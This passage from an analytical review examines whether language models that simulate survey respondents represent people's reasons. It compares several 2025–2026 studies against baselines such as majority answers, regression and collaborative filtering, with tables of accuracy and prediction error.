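A statistical method can also reproduce correlations without using the content of the questions. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) generated invented respondents for a personality questionnaire with a Gaussian rank copula, which draws sets of answers with roughly the same pairwise correlations as real people's. The correlations between personality traits were off by only 0.04 on average, compared with 0.17 when the researchers drew each answer independently. Neither method represents why an outgoing person might also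 be cheerful, but both matched the answer shares for individual questions far better than any of the nine language models in the study.

### Reasons written after the answer

Simulated respondents often give reasons along with their answers, but a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the researchers gave GPT-5.4 survey questions and a group's majority answer to each. They told it to write 60 to 120 words of private, first-person reasoning that led to that answer, then used this reasoning to train other models.

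*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a similar prompt, which supplies the most popular answer in a demographic group and asks for an explanation that states it only at the end. The answer comes from a frequency table, but the text reads as if the reasoning had produced it.

Chain-of-thought prompting is meant to avoid this by having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, from December 2025, compared it with direct prompting and a new method called CLAIMSIM. For each trait in a person's profile, CLAIMSIM has the model generate five claims about the question from the viewpoint of someone with that trait. The model then summarises the claims and notes any contradictions. With all the summaries in its prompt, it answers as the person.

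The researchers simulated how 100 people from the World Values Survey would answer 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. The table shows the share of exact matches on two of these topics.

| Model and topic | Direct | Chain-of-thought | CLAIMSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, gender | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3, gender | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Llama 4, gender | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
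| GPT-4o-mini, politics | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3, politics | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Llama 4, politics | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Chain-of-thought made little difference except for Llama 4 on gender, and CLAIMSIM beat direct prompting in only one of these six rows. CLAIMSIM did produce more varied answers. Its answer distributions were closer to the real ones in only five of the nine combinations of model and topic, although the paper reports that the added variety usually brought them closer. Averaged over all nine, CLAIMSIM's distance from the real distributions was 0.59, slightly larger than the 0.57 for direct prompting (own calculation).

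The chain-of-thought condition was also a doubtful test of reasoning. The prompt included an instruction to reason first, but its response format put the answer before the reasoning. If the outputs matched that format, the written reasoning could not have affected the answers.

CLAIMSIM did produce its claims before the model answered, but it produced them for traits rather than for individual people. One man born in the 1970s, with a middle level of education, had agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. CLAIMSIM produced a claim supporting his view for "male" and one opposing it for "middle education", and the model answered "disagree". The researchers interpret this as a failure to reason about conflicting claims. It could equally be a reasonable guess, because the profile doesn't show which consideration mattered more to this man. On half of the questions, the claims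 all took the same side regardless of the traits.

The paper describes all three methods as slightly better than random, but it doesn't compare them with a majority answer, a lookup table or a regression. The majority answer is the most important omission. When the researchers counted only whether people agreed or disagreed, GPT-4o-mini with direct prompting was right for 52 percent of people on the religion questions, while always choosing the more common side would score at least 50 percent.

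*Survey Response Generation* is a better test because one of its methods required models to write their reasoning before answering. The study tested ten open models on votes in the United States and Germany and on Pew questions about social change. Compared with choosing an option directly, writing the reasoning first lowered macro-F1 by about 0.01 to 0.02 on the three sets of votes and raised it by about 0.04 on the Pew questions.

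This study also had proper baselines, with shuffled human answers as the floor and a tuned random forest as the upper bound. The best prompting methods performed nearly as well as the forest on some datasets. But the forest predicts answers without modelling reasons, so even matching it would not have been evidence that a model does.

*SocioBench* (2025), which also tested the effect of requiring a reason, speculates that having to give one may interfere with how a model chooses its answer.

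### A thinking mode in the German panel

Reasoning might help more when a model has a lot of information about a person. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built digital twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. They used up to 766 of each person's answers, including 38 about demographics, to predict the answers to 183 other questions. They ran three open models with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

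The table shows Qwen 3's results when the prompt listed a person's earlier questions and answers. Accuracy on numerical and ordered scales is based on distance, and the correlations are across people.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy, no thinking | Accuracy, thinking | Correlation, no thinking | Correlation, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.706 | 0.717 | 0.265 | 0.299 |
| Plus a quarter of other answers | 0.706 | 0.707 | 0.248 | 0.359 |
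| Plus half | 0.732 | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.468 |
| Plus three-quarters | 0.754 | 0.753 | 0.434 | 0.565 |
| Plus all | 0.762 | 0.767 | 0.504 | 0.590 |

Thinking barely changed Qwen's accuracy but clearly improved its ranking of people. It raised the correlation by only 0.03 when the prompt gave demographics alone, but by 0.09 to 0.13 when the prompt included other answers, so thinking apparently helped Qwen use those answers. Averaged over the prompts, thinking raised the correlation by 0.07 for Qwen and 0.04 for Gemma 4, and made no clear difference for Ministral 3. The cause is uncertain because the thinking and non-thinking modes of Qwen and Ministral were separately trained versions of each model.

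Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that thinking lets a model weigh competing cues about a person. This may be true even if the cues aren't reasons for the person's answers. Only about 4 percent of the 183 questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Most of the others were about circumstances, such as work, housing, income and migration. One such fact about a person often implies another, and collaborative filtering uses the same links.

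The study included one useful baseline, Qwen 3 with an empty profile, which was 65 to 66 percent accurate. Adding the full set of answers raised accuracy by about 11 points, so the twins did depend on personal information. But Kinzinger and Hartmann included no predictor fitted to human answers, not even one that always chose the most common answer, although they had records from more than 15,000 other participants. With that much data, collaborative filtering would have been hard to beat, and it might have matched the improvement from thinking.

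### Value profiles

A description of someone's values should be closer to their reasons than a list of their answers. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model, Gemma 2 9B, then used this value profile to predict the person's other ratings. The datasets covered political opinions, moral judgements, hate speech and other subjects people disagree about.

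To compare value profiles with other kinds of information, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma for each kind and tested it on new people. They measured

usable information = log-loss without information about the person − log-loss with it.

Past ratings contained the most usable information. Value profiles, which describe a person's values, preserved more than 70 percent of it on the four largest datasets, and they beat demographics on four of the five datasets that recorded demographics. The exception was OpinionQA, a large set of American opinion questions from Pew and the dataset most like the surveys that simulated respondents usually answer. Demographics did better there because they included political affiliation.

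This study's baseline was stronger than most. The copy of Gemma given no information about the person was still trained on other people's ratings, so it could approximate the marginal distribution for familiar questions. However, the main comparison does not include a collaborative filter given the same past ratings. On OpinionQA, about 10,000 people answered questions from a shared set of 77, which would suit matrix factorization.

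The value profiles also came entirely from past ratings, so they could not distinguish Anna from Ben if both had given the same ratings. Asking people directly about their values, which Sorensen and colleagues mention as another way to obtain a profile, would add the missing information.

Much of the gain did not require individual descriptions. When the researchers assigned each person in OpinionQA to one of eight shared profiles, predictions were about as good as with individual profiles. A lookup table could use the profile assignment as one more trait.

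Gemma's predictions change in an understandable way when the meaning of a value profile changes, which is one requirement for modelling reasons. To show that those changes are right, a researcher would have to compare them with the answers of real people whose considerations differ in the same way.

### Changed conditions in the Artificial Societies Benchmark

The benchmark from Chidichimo and colleagues, funded by the company Artificial Societies, comes closer to such a test. It covers nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, most of them with thinking turned off.

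One test adds people's descriptions of themselves to demographic profiles. Participants in the Twin-2K-500 panel had described who they want to be, who they think they ought to be and who they are, in a median total of 117 words. The models then predicted how 430 of these people answered the panel's classic judgement problems. On an error scale from 0 to 1, the descriptions reduced Gemini's error by about 0.03 and GPT's and Claude's by about 0.01, but increased Llama 4 Scout's by 0.01 to 0.02.

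These gains are small, and the descriptions don't give reasons for the answers that the models had to predict. The comparison includes no predictor fitted to human answers, so it shows only whether the descriptions improve predictions based on demographics. For a different set of questions, from the General Social Survey, the paper lists three suitable baselines but doesn't report their scores: the overall answer shares, a regression on demographics, and the answers of the most similar person.

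Another part uses an experiment in which people judged claims on three topics after seeing social media posts about them. They saw all the posts on one topic, but the researchers had removed plausible evidence from the second topic and implausible evidence from the third. A frequency matcher built from ratings collected with all the posts present has no basis for predicting what happens when some are removed. A model that represents how people use evidence should predict whether belief falls and which removal matters more. This is the right kind of test, but the paper doesn't give separate results for it.

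It does give results for an experiment in which 1,280 Finnish adults rated policy arguments from 0 to 10. The researchers varied who was making the argument. Across 24 comparisons, this changed people's ratings by an average of 0.52 points in either direction. A null baseline, which predicts that the messenger makes no difference, would therefore have an average error of 0.52 points, though the paper does not call this prediction a baseline.

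| Predictor | Average error in the effect |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.42 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 |
| No effect | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.58 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.10 |

Five models beat the baseline, Grok by a wide margin, with a skill score of 0.56 (own calculation). Each version of an argument had only about 160 ratings, so sampling noise in the human averages may account for much of Grok's remaining error. Claude had about twice the baseline's error, so it must have exaggerated many of the effects or got their direction wrong.

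Grok's result is better evidence that it models people's reasons than a high score on fixed questions would be, because Grok had to predict how answers change. A stronger baseline could still weaken that evidence. The experiment used the same four messengers on four topics, so the baseline could predict each messenger's effect on one topic from its average effect on the other three. The data are also public, and Chidichimo and colleagues cannot rule out that the models were trained on them.

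A model can also respond to a consideration more consistently than people do. In another experiment, people stated how strongly they would believe something if 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of scientists agreed on it. About 48 percent of them lowered their belief at least once as the agreement rose. None of the nine models did this for anyone they simulated.
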